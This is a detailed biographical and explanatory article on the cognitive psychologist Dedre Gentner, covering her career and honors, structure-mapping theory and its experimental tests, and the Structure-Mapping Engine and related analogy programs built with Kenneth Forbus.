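# Dedre Gentner: Career and Work on Analogy

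## Who is Dedre Gentner, and what posts and honors mark the career?

Dedre Gentner is an American cognitive psychologist at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois, whose main subject for more than four decades has been analogy. An analogy is a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not they look alike. The Franklin Institute, a science museum in Philadelphia, gave Gentner a medal in 2026, and its profile, *Dedre Gentner*, includes a common classroom example in which electricity is compared to water flowing through pipes. Psychologists call the familiar side of the comparison, water, the base, and the side the learner is trying to understand, electricity, the target. A pump drives water around a loop of pipe much as a battery drives current around a circuit, and a narrow stretch of pipe holds back the flow much as a resistor does,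 so a student who knows a little plumbing can make a fair guess at what a weaker battery will do.

Gentner is best known for structure-mapping theory, which dates from the early 1980s and holds that people understand analogies by matching the relations in two cases. Computer scientists have since turned it into a working program, and Gentner and many collaborators have tested it on adults, children and infants.

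### Physics, Ghana and San Diego

Gentner earned an honors B.A. in physics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1967, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2020). She then did graduate work in physics at the University of Chicago. The Franklin Institute's profile includes this work, but the CV lists only completed degrees under education. Her time at Chicago cannot have lasted much more than a year, because she taught at Achimota Preparatory School in Ghana from 1968 to 1970. Teaching there gave her a lasting interest in how children's thinking develops, which is the subject of much of her later research.

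Gentner moved to the University of California, San Diego, in 1970 and completed a Ph.D. in psychology there in 1974. The most important people to Gentner in those years were Donald Norman, who supervised the doctorate, and David Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist on the same faculty. According to the biography in the Cognitive Science Society's *David E. Rumelhart Prize*, Gentner worked with Rumelhart on how people represent verb meanings and wrote a dissertation on verbs of possession. The society also traces Gentner's later work on metaphor and analogy to their exchanges.

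### A research company, then Illinois

Gentner's first academic job was an assistant professorship at the University of Washington, from 1974 to 1977. Gentner then spent seven years as a scientist at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research and engineering company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The firm began as an acoustics consultancy, moved into computing, and in 1969 built the switching computers for the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. It also employed psychologists, who worked with its computer scientists on government research contracts.

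Much of the work that later earned Gentner honors dates from this period in industry. In 1981 Gentner presented a paper called "Generative analogies as mental models" at the third annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. In 1983 Gentner and Albert Stevens published *Mental Models*, an edited volume on how people picture the workings of things. The journal *Cognitive Science* published Gentner's article setting out structure-mapping theory the same year. Gentner did not hold a professorship when the book and article appeared.

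Gentner returned to academia in 1984 as an associate professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and became a full professor in 1989. While at Illinois, Gentner created the structure-mapping engine, a computer program, with Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus.

### Northwestern since 1990

Gentner has been a professor of psychology at Northwestern University since 1990 and has held the Alice Gabrielle Twight professorship since 2007. *Dedre Gentner*, her profile at Northwestern's School of Education and Social Policy, also lists her as a professor of learning sciences, the study of how people learn in classrooms and elsewhere.

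Gentner's largest administrative job was directing Northwestern's Cognitive Science Program, which she helped found between 1990 and 1992. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, philosophers and others, so the program had to draw its staff from several departments. Northwestern University's *Three Weinberg College Faculty Elected to National Academy of Sciences* (2021) lists her as director from 1990 to 2007, but the service section of her CV gives 1992 to 2015. The later dates are almost certainly right. The university's *Dedre Gentner Awarded Rumelhart Prize in Cognitive Science* still described her as director in July 2015, and its *Dedre Gentner awarded 2025 Benjamin Franklin Medal* credits her with more than two decades in charge, which rules out a 17-year term. The shorter span probably comes from another line of the CV, where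 Gentner listed her professorship and the directorship together under 1990 to 2007. Only the professorship changed in 2007, when her named chair began.

Since 2007 Gentner has also been a co-director of the Spatial Intelligence and Learning Center, which spans several universities and studies how people learn spatial skills such as reading maps, picturing shapes and following diagrams. Another co-director is Nora Newcombe, a developmental psychologist at Temple University. Northwestern has at different times called Gentner the center's associate director and its co-principal investigator (a scientist who shares responsibility for a grant), but "co-director" is the title in Gentner's CV and the one the Franklin Institute used in 2026.

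The largest grant in the CV, about $3.7 million for 2011 to 2018, funded the center. Gentner held it with Newcombe and three other researchers. The next largest, $1.9 million from the US Office of Naval Research, funded work with Forbus on analogy in autonomous systems and social reasoning. Two smaller National Science Foundation grants, held with Sue Hespos, who studies infants, paid for studies of how the ability to see relations begins. A fifth grant, from the US Institute of Education Sciences, was for work on the layout of teaching materials in science and mathematics. The five grants total roughly $6.6 million, most of it shared with other researchers.

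Outside Northwestern, Gentner's longest service has been to the Cognitive Science Society, the field's main scholarly body. She was its president in 1993–1994, sat on its governing board from 1999 to 2005 and rejoined the board in 2015. From 2001 to 2006 she was an associate editor of the society's journal, *Cognitive Science*, which had published her 1983 article. The society named her one of its first fellows in 2003. She also sat on the advisory board of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics from 2006 to 2012. She co-edited two more books, *The Analogical Mind* (2001) with Keith Holyoak and Boicho Kokinov, and *Language in Mind* (2003) with Susan Goldin-Meadow.

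### The academies

The American Psychological Association and the Association for Psychological Science were the first learned societies to elect Gentner as a fellow, both in 1995. Gentner's 2020 CV gives 2010 for election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and 2004 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. However, the academy's own membership record, *Dedre Gentner*, gives 2004 for its election, and is the more reliable source for that date. The two entries were most likely swapped in the CV because the names are so easily confused. Northwestern has twice listed Gentner as a fellow of an "American Academy for the Advancement of Science", which does not exist. If the entries were swapped, the association's fellowship would date from 2010, though that is only an inference.

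The National Academy of Sciences elected Gentner in April 2021. Membership is among the highest honors for a scientist in the United States. Existing members elect new ones for distinguished and continuing achievements in original research, and in 2021 they elected 120 from the United States and 30 from abroad. Two of Gentner's Northwestern colleagues, an anthropologist and a chemist, were elected at the same time.

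### The prizes

Gentner won the 2016 David E. Rumelhart Prize, the award closest to her own field. The Cognitive Science Society gives it each year for a significant contemporary contribution to the theoretical foundations of human cognition. It comes with a bronze medal and $100,000 from a fund set up by Robert Glushko, a former doctoral student of Rumelhart's, and Pamela Samuelson. The society announced Gentner as the sixteenth recipient on July 24, 2015, at its meeting in Pasadena, California. The prize is dated 2016 because the winner receives it and lectures at the following year's meeting, which was in Philadelphia.

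Northwestern University, Gentner's employer, called the prize the most important in cognitive science. The university had an interest in saying so, but the list of other recipients supports the description fairly well. It includes Judea Pearl, who developed the mathematics of reasoning about causes, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff. Gentner was a former president and editor of the society that gave the prize, though a committee of researchers from across the field chose the winner.

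The Cognitive Science Society praised Gentner for combining psychological theory, experiment and computation. It also noted that an interest in how people represent relationships runs through Gentner's work on verbs, mental models, similarity and children's word learning. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist then at Berkeley who sat on the selection committee, called the approach "systematic and multidisciplinary" and pointed to its use of ideas from computer science and linguistics.

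Gentner had worked with Rumelhart as a student, and she said the medal was doubly meaningful for being named after a man "whose ideas have been of major importance in my work." Rumelhart worked in both the symbolic and non-symbolic traditions. In artificial intelligence he is famous for back-propagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks, but he also built models of story understanding, metaphor and analogy, and he held that cognitive science needed formal theories to be a science. Gentner probably had that other work in mind, since her structure-mapping theory deals in explicit statements about things and relations. The prize covers both symbolic and non-symbolic work.

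Also in 2016, the American Psychological Association gave Gentner its Award for Distinguished Scientific Contributions, which recognizes theoretical or experimental work in basic psychology. The citation covers structure-mapping theory, the argument that analogy is a central mechanism of learning, and the research on relational language, words such as "between" or "cause" that name relations. It also links these ideas to the design of better learning tools. Its emphasis differs a little from the Rumelhart committee's, with less on computation and more on children. Gentner's article in *American Psychologist* that year, "Language as cognitive tool kit", took up the same theme.

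Gentner received the Norman Anderson Lifetime Achievement Award from the Society of Experimental Psychologists in 2020. In 2022 the Association for Psychological Science gave Gentner the William James Fellow Award, which honors a lifetime of significant intellectual contributions to the basic science of psychology. The association's announcement, *Fifteen Psychological Scientists Receive APS's 2022 Lifetime Achievement Awards*, cites Gentner's research on analogy and metaphor in reasoning, learning and discovery. It also cites two specific findings, on how children learn spatial categories and how adults can become quicker and more accurate at spotting differences and structural errors.

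Gentner's most recent major honor is the Benjamin Franklin Medal in Computer and Cognitive Science from the Franklin Institute, which has given awards for science and technology since its founding in 1824. A volunteer committee of scientists and engineers chooses the medalists. The institute honored Gentner for "elucidating the unique power of human thought", including its roots in language, metaphors, maps and analogies, and for finding new ways to strengthen those skills. Its profile discusses at length Gentner's studies of analogy in the history of science, including Johannes Kepler's comparison of light with a force from the sun. Kepler reasoned that this force weakens with distance, as lamplight does, and so moves the outer planets more slowly.

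The Franklin Institute dates this medal 2026, although Northwestern's headline dated it 2025. Since 1997 it has identified its awards by the year of presentation, according to a note on past winners in the institute's *The 2026 Franklin Institute Laureates* (2026). Northwestern published the news in November 2025, and the ceremony took place in Philadelphia on April 30, 2026. Gentner was also due to give a public lecture at Temple University that day, titled "Why We're So Smart: Analogy and Abstraction Drive Human Learning". Newcombe, the co-director from the spatial learning center, was the institute's sponsor for the award. Donald Norman, Gentner's doctoral supervisor, had won a Franklin medal twenty years earlier.

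### Present role

Gentner had not retired as of July 2026. Northwestern University's psychology department still listed her in *Core Faculty* as Alice Gabrielle Twight Professor in the cognitive area, without "emeritus". Her listed research interests were analogical processing, language and learning.

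## How did Gentner arrive at structure-mapping theory, and what does it say?

Structure-mapping theory grew out of a method for writing down what verbs mean. In the early 1970s the LNR research group at San Diego, which included Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, drew the meaning of a sentence as a network, with points for people and things and labelled links for the relations between them. Gentner applied the method to verbs of possession in her dissertation and published a chapter on them, *Evidence for the psychological reality of semantic components* (1975).

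### From verbs to analogies

In Gentner's analysis, "Ida gives Sam a rose" means that Ida performs some unspecified action, which causes possession of the rose to pass from her to Sam. The meaning of "give" therefore includes an act, a change of possession and a causal link between them. "Sell" has more of these parts. When Ida sells Sam the rose, the rose passes to Sam, money passes to Ida, and each transfer happens because of the other. In *Validation of a Related-Component Model of Verb Meaning*, Gentner treated "give" and "take" as parts nested inside "buy", "sell" and "spend", and used a comprehension study with children to test what this implies about the order in which they learn the words.

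In *Testing The Psychological Reality of a Representational Model*, Gentner described the parts as the "almost inevitable inferences" a listener makes on hearing the verb. Anyone who hears that Ida sold Sam a rose knows that Sam now has it. The causal link differs in kind from the other parts because it joins two statements (Ida acted, the rose changed hands), while possession joins a person and a thing. That difference became central to the theory of analogy. Gentner's 1983 article cites the LNR group's work as a model for its notation.

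Rumelhart had his own theory of analogy, which Gentner did not adopt. Gentner (2025) recounts in *Analogy* that Rumelhart and a co-author proposed in 1973 that people solve puzzles such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?" by placing the animals in a mental space. On this account, people answer "fox" because it lies in the same position relative to the wolf as the donkey does to the horse. Ten years later, Gentner objected that such spaces represent the attributes of things well but can barely express relations between them, especially relations between relations. She based her account of analogy on the kind of network she had used for verbs.

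### Electricity as water and as crowds

At Bolt Beranek and Newman, Gentner turned to mental models, the working pictures people use to predict how a device or a physical process will behave. Albert Stevens had already helped develop the model behind Gentner's 1977 study of children's analogies, and he and Gentner edited *Mental Models* in 1983. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird published a book with the same title that year. According to Anderson, Howe and Tolmie, Johnson-Laird's book is about mental models in general, while the chapters in the edited volume cover particular cases such as heat, electricity and falling objects.

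Gentner wrote the electricity chapter, *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983), with Donald Gentner of the University of California, San Diego. They asked whether people use analogies to reason. Someone who talks of current "flowing" may be drawing conclusions from what water does, which they called generative analogy, or may reason in some other way and only borrow the words, which they called surface terminology.

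To decide between these, they needed problems that nobody could answer by word association. They started with a simple circuit of one battery and one resistor, then added a second battery or a second resistor, either in series (on the same path as the first) or in parallel (on a separate branch). Most beginners assume that adding a battery increases the current and adding a resistor reduces it. This is true in series but not in parallel, where two batteries drive the same current as one and two resistors let through more current than one.

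Thinking of electricity as water makes the battery result easy to see. The pressure at the bottom of a reservoir depends on the height of the water, so stacking one reservoir on another doubles the pressure, while setting them side by side leaves it unchanged. But people who picture resistors as narrow pipes tend to count two obstacles whether the pipes are in series or in parallel. Thinking of a moving crowd makes the resistor result easy to see, because if a resistor is a gate, two gates side by side let through twice as many people. Nothing in a crowd naturally corresponds to a battery, though. Gentner and Gentner therefore predicted that people who think of water would do better on batteries and people who think of crowds would do better on resistors. One interviewee who was thinking of water wrongly predicted less current through parallel resistors, then got the right answer after the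 experimenter suggested imagining a crowd.

In the first experiment, 36 students with little knowledge of physics compared the circuits and then reported how they had pictured electricity. The main analysis included only 15 of them: seven who had consistently thought of flowing fluid and understood reservoirs, and eight who had consistently thought of moving objects. The results went in the predicted direction. Gentner and Gentner reported a significant interaction between model and component, F(1,13) = 4.53, p < .05, but this F is slightly below the 4.67 required at that level. With so few people in the analysis, the result is only suggestive.

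The second experiment was a better test of cause because the experimenters chose which model each student learned. Each of 18 students read a page that explained electricity through reservoirs, pumps, or a crowd of mice running a race course while a loudspeaker urged them on. On questions about parallel resistors, 93% of the mouse group's answers gave a current equal to or greater than that of a single resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. This scoring was generous because it accepted "equal," which is wrong. On a stricter measure, the mouse group scored 71%, the pump group 50%, and the reservoir group 40%, but the difference was not significant.

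The prediction about batteries failed. The reservoir group judged the voltage of parallel batteries correctly 40% of the time and the mouse group 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gentner and Gentner had anticipated that students might not understand the base itself, so they had also asked about it. The reservoir group answered only 35% of the questions about water flow correctly, so they could hardly have applied to batteries a distinction they did not grasp in water. Teachers who explain circuits by comparing them to plumbing face the same difficulty.

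### The rules

The chapter used a set of rules that Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, laid out in full the same year. The article begins with the account of similarity that the psychologist Amos Tversky had published in 1977. Tversky treated each thing as a set of features. In his contrast model, two things are more similar the more features they share, and less similar the more features belong to only one of them:

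s(A, B) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures the weight of a set of features, and the Greek letters determine how much each set counts. Gentner thought this reasonable for ordinary similarity but wrong for analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Both tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as good if their shapes differed. Similarly, the number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. But "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", because only the relation "twice as great" matters.

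Gentner's remedy was to sort features by their logical form. An attribute describes one thing, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more, as in ATTRACTS(sun, planet). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as CAUSE does when one event brings about another. If b₁, b₂ and so on are things in the base, and t₁, t₂ and so on are their counterparts in the target, the rules are:

- Drop attributes. A(b₁) does not become A(t₁).
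- Try to keep relations. R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- Prefer relations that a higher-order relation ties together. R′(R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₃, b₄)) becomes R′(R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₃, t₄)).

The last rule, the systematicity principle, is the most distinctive part of the theory. Many accounts could include the idea that analogies are about relations, but any two situations share countless relations, so a theory also has to explain why people notice some and ignore the rest.

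The line between attributes and relations is less clear than the notation suggests. "Large" looks like an attribute, but a large star is large only compared with other stars. Gentner counted it as an attribute when the standard of comparison lies outside the situation, and counted "larger than the planet" as a relation because the planet is part of the situation. A logician could also rewrite any relation as an attribute. Gentner answered that the notation must follow how people think of a situation. This is reasonable, but it means the theory makes definite predictions only when there is independent evidence of how people think of the situation.

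Later work spells out two constraints on the matching process, which psychologists call structural alignment. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate them with a simple analogy in which Fido chased Fluffy, and likewise Fluffy chased Squeaky. Parallel connectivity requires that when two relations match, the things in them match by role. Since the two chases match, Fido the chaser goes with Fluffy the chaser, and Fluffy the chased goes with Squeaky. One-to-one correspondence allows each thing only one partner, so Fluffy cannot also be matched with herself, even though she appears in both chases. In her 1983 article, Gentner treated one-to-one matching as the usual case in explanatory analogies and allowed exceptions.

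In that article, Gentner also required the relations to be identical. She reasoned that if they only had to be similar, a theorist would have to explain their similarity by the similarity of their parts, and so on without end. The requirement has since loosened a little. If Fido raced around after Fluffy and Mary repeatedly texted Fred, people can redescribe both events as pursuit, which makes the relations identical.

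An alignment can lead to new inferences when the base contains something the target lacks. Suppose Fluffy hid because Fido was chasing her. A person who accepts the analogy may guess that Squeaky hid as well. This guess is called a candidate inference, and it may be false. Gentner and Forbus give another example from US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who in 2013 opposed the decision to strike down part of the Voting Rights Act. She compared discarding a law that was still preventing discrimination to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. The listener already knows that throwing away the umbrella is a mistake and infers that discarding the law is one too.

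### The atom and the solar system

Gentner's main example compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system. She called it the Rutherford analogy, after the physicist Ernest Rutherford. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron. The rules sort what a person knows about the solar system as follows.

| Statement about the base | Kind | Result in the target |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | Drops out |
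| The sun is hotter than the planet | Isolated relation | Drops out |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Relation within a system | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| The sun attracts the planet | Relation within a system | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Relation within a system | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The attraction causes the revolving | Higher-order relation | The attraction causes the revolving |

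"Hotter than" and "more massive than" have the same form, and both are true of the sun and a planet. Only the second carries over in the analogy, because mass belongs to a system of relations that constrain one another. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. Changing the sun's temperature, in this picture, would not affect the other relations. Physicists express the system in the base as F = Gmm′/R², where m and m′ are the two masses, R is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. In the target the matching equation is F = −qq′/R², with electric charges in place of masses.

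That substitution hides a complication, which Gentner and Gentner discussed in a footnote. Mass has two roles in the solar system. It sets the strength of the attraction, which charge does in the atom, and it determines which body moves more, which mass also does in the atom. The analogy therefore contains two overlapping systems, which pair the same objects but different properties. The revolving electron also shows why candidate inferences need checking, since modern physics has given up the idea that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun.

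Gentner used another example to show that the systematicity principle can select causal knowledge without a separate rule to look for causes. Suppose a teacher explains how a warm house loses heat by comparing heat to water. The listener knows that a vessel of water may have a lid, and also that water flows out if the vessel is punctured. People use the fact about the puncture in the analogy and ignore the lid. The systematicity principle selects the puncture by form alone, because "if punctured, then it flows" nests statements inside a causal relation, while "it holds water and has a lid" only lists them. A rule that analogies select causal knowledge would exclude analogies based on other kinds of relation. Saying instead that they select "appropriate" knowledge would be vague, and also false, because people understand bad analogies too.

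Gentner used the same distinctions to relate analogy to other kinds of comparison. A comparison is a literal similarity when both attributes and relations match, as between our solar system and another with a yellow star. It is mere appearance when only attributes match, as when a sunflower looks like the sun. An analogy becomes more like a literal similarity as more attributes match, and more like a general law as the objects in the base become more abstract. "The atom is a central force system", for example, uses the same relations as the comparison with the solar system, but there is no yellow star to disregard. Most metaphors are analogies under this scheme. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he doesn't mean that she is hot and gaseous. Some metaphors do rest on an attribute, such as "She's a giraffe", meaning that she is tall.

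### Testing the theory

The 1983 article offered some evidence for the theory. People wrote down what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges who did not know the purpose of the study sorted each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of the individual objects did not. People also rated as most apt the analogies for which they had written the most about relations. These results support the theory's focus on relations but do not test systematicity.

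Catherine Clement and Gentner tested that principle in 1991. According to Gentner and Forbus, they found that people choose what to include in an analogy by whether it belongs to a connected system that both cases share. People give less weight to a fact that matches on its own than to one whose causes also match. Brian Bowdle and Gentner added in 1997 that people prefer to carry inferences from the more systematic case to the less systematic one. These findings are the most direct support for the claim that people match cases by the connections between relations as well as by the relations themselves.

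Another test came from a conjecture in the 1983 article. Gentner and Forbus had watched someone work out how water behaves in a narrowed pipe. The person thought first of a narrowed hose, then of trains speeding up and slowing down, and finally reached the general principle that water speeds up and loses pressure in a constriction. Gentner suggested that the comparisons easiest to think of are the least useful. A hose comes to mind easily because it looks like a pipe, but it shares so much with the pipe that nobody can tell which features matter. A train is hard to think of because it shares little with the pipe except the relations that matter.

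In 1993 Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Forbus tested separately which cases people recall and which matches they consider sound. In studies of this kind, people memorize a set of cases and later see new ones that resemble the old either on the surface or in their relations. The new cases mostly reminded people of old ones that were similar on the surface. But when people judged how well one case supported conclusions about another, they favored shared relations. People can evidently recognize a good analogy that they would not have thought of themselves, so a theory of how people match cases cannot also explain how they recall them.

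Critics replied that memorizing an experimenter's stories is unlike ordinary life, and that people produce many more analogies when they are trying to persuade someone. But people may invent those analogies on the spot, which makes them weak evidence about memory. Gentner regards a 2015 study by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino as settling the matter. They asked participants for a persuasive analogy to fit a new situation that had the same underlying relations as a scene in a film they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of participants drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Surface likeness therefore matters outside the memory laboratory, although people sometimes recall a relevant case without it. Gentner adds that experts are better than novices at recalling cases by their relations, and that in daily life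 things that look alike often work alike.

In 2011, Phillip Wolff and Gentner examined the order of events within a single comparison. Structure-mapping theory predicts that people first match the two terms, with no direction, and only then project inferences from base to target. "Some salesmen are bulldozers" makes sense and "some bulldozers are salesmen" does not, but the two sentences should seem equally sensible for a moment, until the inferences set them apart. On a more intuitive account, people begin with bulldozers, extract the idea of crushing resistance and then apply it to salesmen.

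In an experiment that Gentner and Forbus describe, people judged whether briefly shown statements were comprehensible. When they had to answer within 500 milliseconds, they accepted forward and reversed metaphors equally often. At 1,600 milliseconds, they strongly preferred the forward versions. Even at the short deadline, they rejected scrambled sentences and accepted literally true ones, so they were not merely guessing and had taken in some meaning before direction made any difference. The result counts against theories on which people must first extract a pattern from the base. It also refines the 1983 article, in which Gentner, for simplicity, described people as pairing up the objects before carrying over the relations, though she noted that the real order varies.

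### Do goals shape the mapping?

Keith Holyoak, Gentner's later co-editor, objected that the theory leaves out people's goals. Writing in 1985 about problem solving, he defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal" and proposed that the goal guides the mapping process itself. The objection has force, because a plumber and a poet may both compare the heart to a pump but will draw different things from the comparison. Someone solving a problem also has little use for a deep, well-connected set of relations that is irrelevant to the solution.

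Gentner had already given the core of a reply in 1983. Readers can work out what "man bites dog" means from its grammar, however unlikely the event. If they could understand only plausible sentences, nobody could tell them anything new. Similarly, people need to work out what an analogy implies before they ask whether the implication is apt or correct. If usefulness governed the matching, an analogy could never surprise anyone. In Gentner's current account, goals come in after the mapping, when people evaluate an inference. They check that it is structurally consistent, that it does not contradict what they know about the target and, if they have a goal, that it is relevant to that goal.

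Gentner's reply explains how an analogy can lead someone to a conclusion they were not looking for better than Holyoak's definition does. It is less decisive about problem solving, because a goal can also affect which facts a person has in mind before matching starts, so an effect of goals on the final answer does not by itself show that they steer the matching. Gentner believes researchers have since converged on much of the structural account, but a related dispute with Holyoak continues. In 2008 he and Hee Seung Lee argued that causal analogies need processes of their own, because knowing causes lets people predict whether an outcome will occur. Gentner and others maintain that causal, perceptual and mathematical analogies all show the same pattern of inference.

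## What did Gentner and Kenneth Forbus build, and what do they conclude about AI?

At the University of Illinois, Gentner worked with Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT, and Brian Falkenhainer to create a computer program that applies the rules of structure mapping. A program has to follow the rules as written, while a theorist applying them by hand may pick the matches that suit the theory without noticing. Forbus and Falkenhainer were members of the university's Qualitative Reasoning Group. Forbus specialized in describing physical processes in terms such as "the higher the pressure, the faster the flow" instead of exact numbers. He and Gentner had already studied how people reason about water in a narrowed pipe.

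Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner introduced the program, usually known as SME, in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (1986). Gentner credits Falkenhainer and Forbus with writing it. In a longer 1989 article with the same main title, Falkenhainer and colleagues call SME a tool kit because researchers can use it to build and compare different matching procedures that all fit the theory.

### Water and heat

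SME takes two descriptions as input, each a set of statements about things and relations. Gentner and Forbus illustrate it with an analogy meant to teach how heat flows. In the base, a pipe joins a large beaker to a small vial, and water flows from the beaker to the vial. The description includes the facts that the pressure is greater in the beaker and that this difference causes the flow. It also includes the unhelpful facts that the beaker is wider than the vial and that water is a liquid. In the target, a metal bar joins warm coffee to an ice cube. The coffee is warmer than the ice cube, heat flows along the bar, and coffee is a liquid. The target description doesn't give the cause of the heat flow.

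In the first stage, SME pairs every statement in the base with every statement in the target that has the same relation or attribute, even if the pairs are incompatible with each other. "Greater than" occurs twice in the base and once in the target, so SME pairs the temperature comparison with both the pressure comparison and the diameter comparison. Each match also pairs the things that play the same role in the two statements. So water is paired with heat, because both flow, and with coffee, because both are liquids. SME requires relations to be identical but lets quantities differ when the relation around them matches, so pressure can match temperature.

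The second stage sorts these pairs into clusters, called kernels, that contain no contradictions. SME applies the systematicity principle by scoring a deep kernel, in which some relations govern others, higher than a flat one with the same number of statements. The best kernel in the example, which matches pressure with temperature and water flow with heat flow, scores 0.98. The other two score 0.02 and 0.0004.

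In the third stage, SME starts from the best kernel and adds any others that fit. None fit here, because the diameter match would give the temperature comparison a second partner, and the liquid match would pair water with coffee when water is already paired with heat. SME then looks for statements in the base that connect to the matched system but have no counterpart in the target. It finds the causal link and carries it over as a candidate inference that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. Other programs or people have to check whether the inference is true.

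Matching of this kind is computationally hard. Ten things in one case can pair with ten in another in more than 3.6 million ways, and twenty can pair with twenty in more than two quintillion. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. SME avoids most of the search by starting only from identical or nearly identical relations. It then merges kernels with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available piece at each step and never revises earlier choices. The result may not be the best possible mapping, but computing time grows only as n² log n, where n is the size of the descriptions, so doubling n slightly more than quadruples the time.

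Other models, such as John Hummel and Keith Holyoak's LISA, keep the problem small by first choosing a structure in one case and then projecting it onto the other. Gentner and Forbus prefer to align first because this doesn't require choosing in advance which part of the base matters. The comparison can then reveal a pattern that was not evident in either case alone, which they regard as essential for explaining discovery and early learning.

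SME also resembles people in keeping different ways of matching two scenes separate. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, describe two pictures, one of a robot repairing something and the other of a man repairing a robot. People can match robot with robot, or repairer with repairer, but they don't mix the two. SME likewise produces two separate mappings and usually scores the one based on roles higher. Holyoak's earlier program ACME produced a single mapping that mixed them.

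### Memory, learning and drawings

Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling*, argue that the same comparison processes operate in everything from visual perception to conceptual change. If so, SME should be useful in larger programs. Forbus's group has built many programs that include it.

MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen", models how one situation reminds a person of another. Its first stage reduces every case in memory to a list of numbers that leaves out how the parts connect, so "Fido chased Fluffy" looks the same as "Fluffy chased Fido". Comparing these lists takes little enough computation to do across a large memory. SME then examines the few cases that pass. This design offers an explanation for the 1993 recall results, in which surface likeness brought cases to mind but shared relations made them convincing.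 A case that shares relations but lacks surface likeness often fails the first stage, so SME never compares it.

SAGE models generalization. It uses SME to compare examples one after another and builds up a description of what they share, with probabilities attached. An early version reproduced the way infants generalize across simple grammatical patterns.

CogSketch applies SME to pictures. It identifies which shapes in a drawing are above, inside or touching others, splits shapes into edges and groups similar shapes. Lovett and Forbus (2017) used it to model Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning in which a person chooses which of six to eight images completes a grid. The model first describes how the images change along each of the top two rows and uses SME to compare the two descriptions. If they are too different, it describes the rows in another way. It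 then applies the shared pattern to the bottom row to infer the missing image and chooses the closest answer. When it can't infer an image, it tries each answer in the gap and keeps the one that makes the bottom row most like the other rows.

The model solved 56 of the 60 problems, 43 of them by inferring the missing image. This put it in the 75th percentile of American adults on norms from 1993. Gentner and Forbus's 2025 article says the 61st percentile, but in the original paper that is the rank of the Northwestern students whom Lovett and Forbus tested for comparison. Both percentiles are inflated because the norms are old and scores on the test tend to rise over time. In Northwestern Engineering's *Making A.I. Systems that See the World as Humans Do* (2017), Forbus put as much weight on the model's errors as on its score, because the problems that are hard for people are also hard for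 the model. That is better evidence of a humanlike process than a high score, which a program could reach by quite different means.

CogSketch has also brought SME into classrooms through exercises called sketch worksheets. An instructor draws the solution to a problem and attaches advice to particular facts about it, for example that one layer of rock lies above another. When a student draws an answer, SME aligns the two sketches and finds differences between corresponding parts. The student then gets the advice for those differences. Instructors can find more than 30 worksheets for introductory geoscience online.

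The most ambitious of these systems is Companion, which combines SME, MAC/FAC and SAGE with language abilities. It has learned games, solved textbook problems and acquired knowledge by reading. In *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2017), Forbus and Hinrichs say they aim to create human-level AI as software that collaborates with people. This is more Forbus's goal than Gentner's.

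### The dispute over hand-coded inputs

A weakness of the water and heat example is that whoever wrote the descriptions used the word FLOW for both, and so had already noticed much of the similarity that SME finds. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, made this kind of objection to a whole tradition of AI research. They argued that the hard part of thinking is turning a confusing situation into a description that brings out what matters. Programs such as SME, they wrote, start with small descriptions in which a person has already selected the relevant facts. They also denied that a separate "representation module" could one day supply the descriptions, because they thought perceiving a situation and finding analogies for it were inseparable.

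Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had built a rival program, Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat builds part of its description of the letters while it looks for a match, so it may treat "aa" as a single unit because that helps it find one.

Forbus and colleagues replied that SME's inputs usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, as the beaker's diameter shows. They added that other programs had often supplied the inputs. Their main example was Falkenhainer's PHINEAS, which received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water and had no theory of heat. It found a stored case in which flowing liquid evened out two pressures, matched the two cases with SME, and proposed a new process in which temperature takes the place of pressure. The proposal did not specify what the heat flows through. PHINEAS inferred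 from its general knowledge that an immersed brick touches the water, and used that contact as the path. It then simulated the new process to check whether it produced the observed changes.

They also turned the charge against Copycat, whose designers had set by hand which concepts could stand in for one another and how readily. Even with full knowledge of planets and letters, Copycat could not decide whether "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter" unless someone had specified that distance from the sun can stand in for alphabetical order. It also had no memory of past cases and could not learn. In reply to the claim that perception and analogy are inseparable, they pointed out that physiologists learn a great deal by studying the heart and lungs separately, even though the two organs depend on each other completely.

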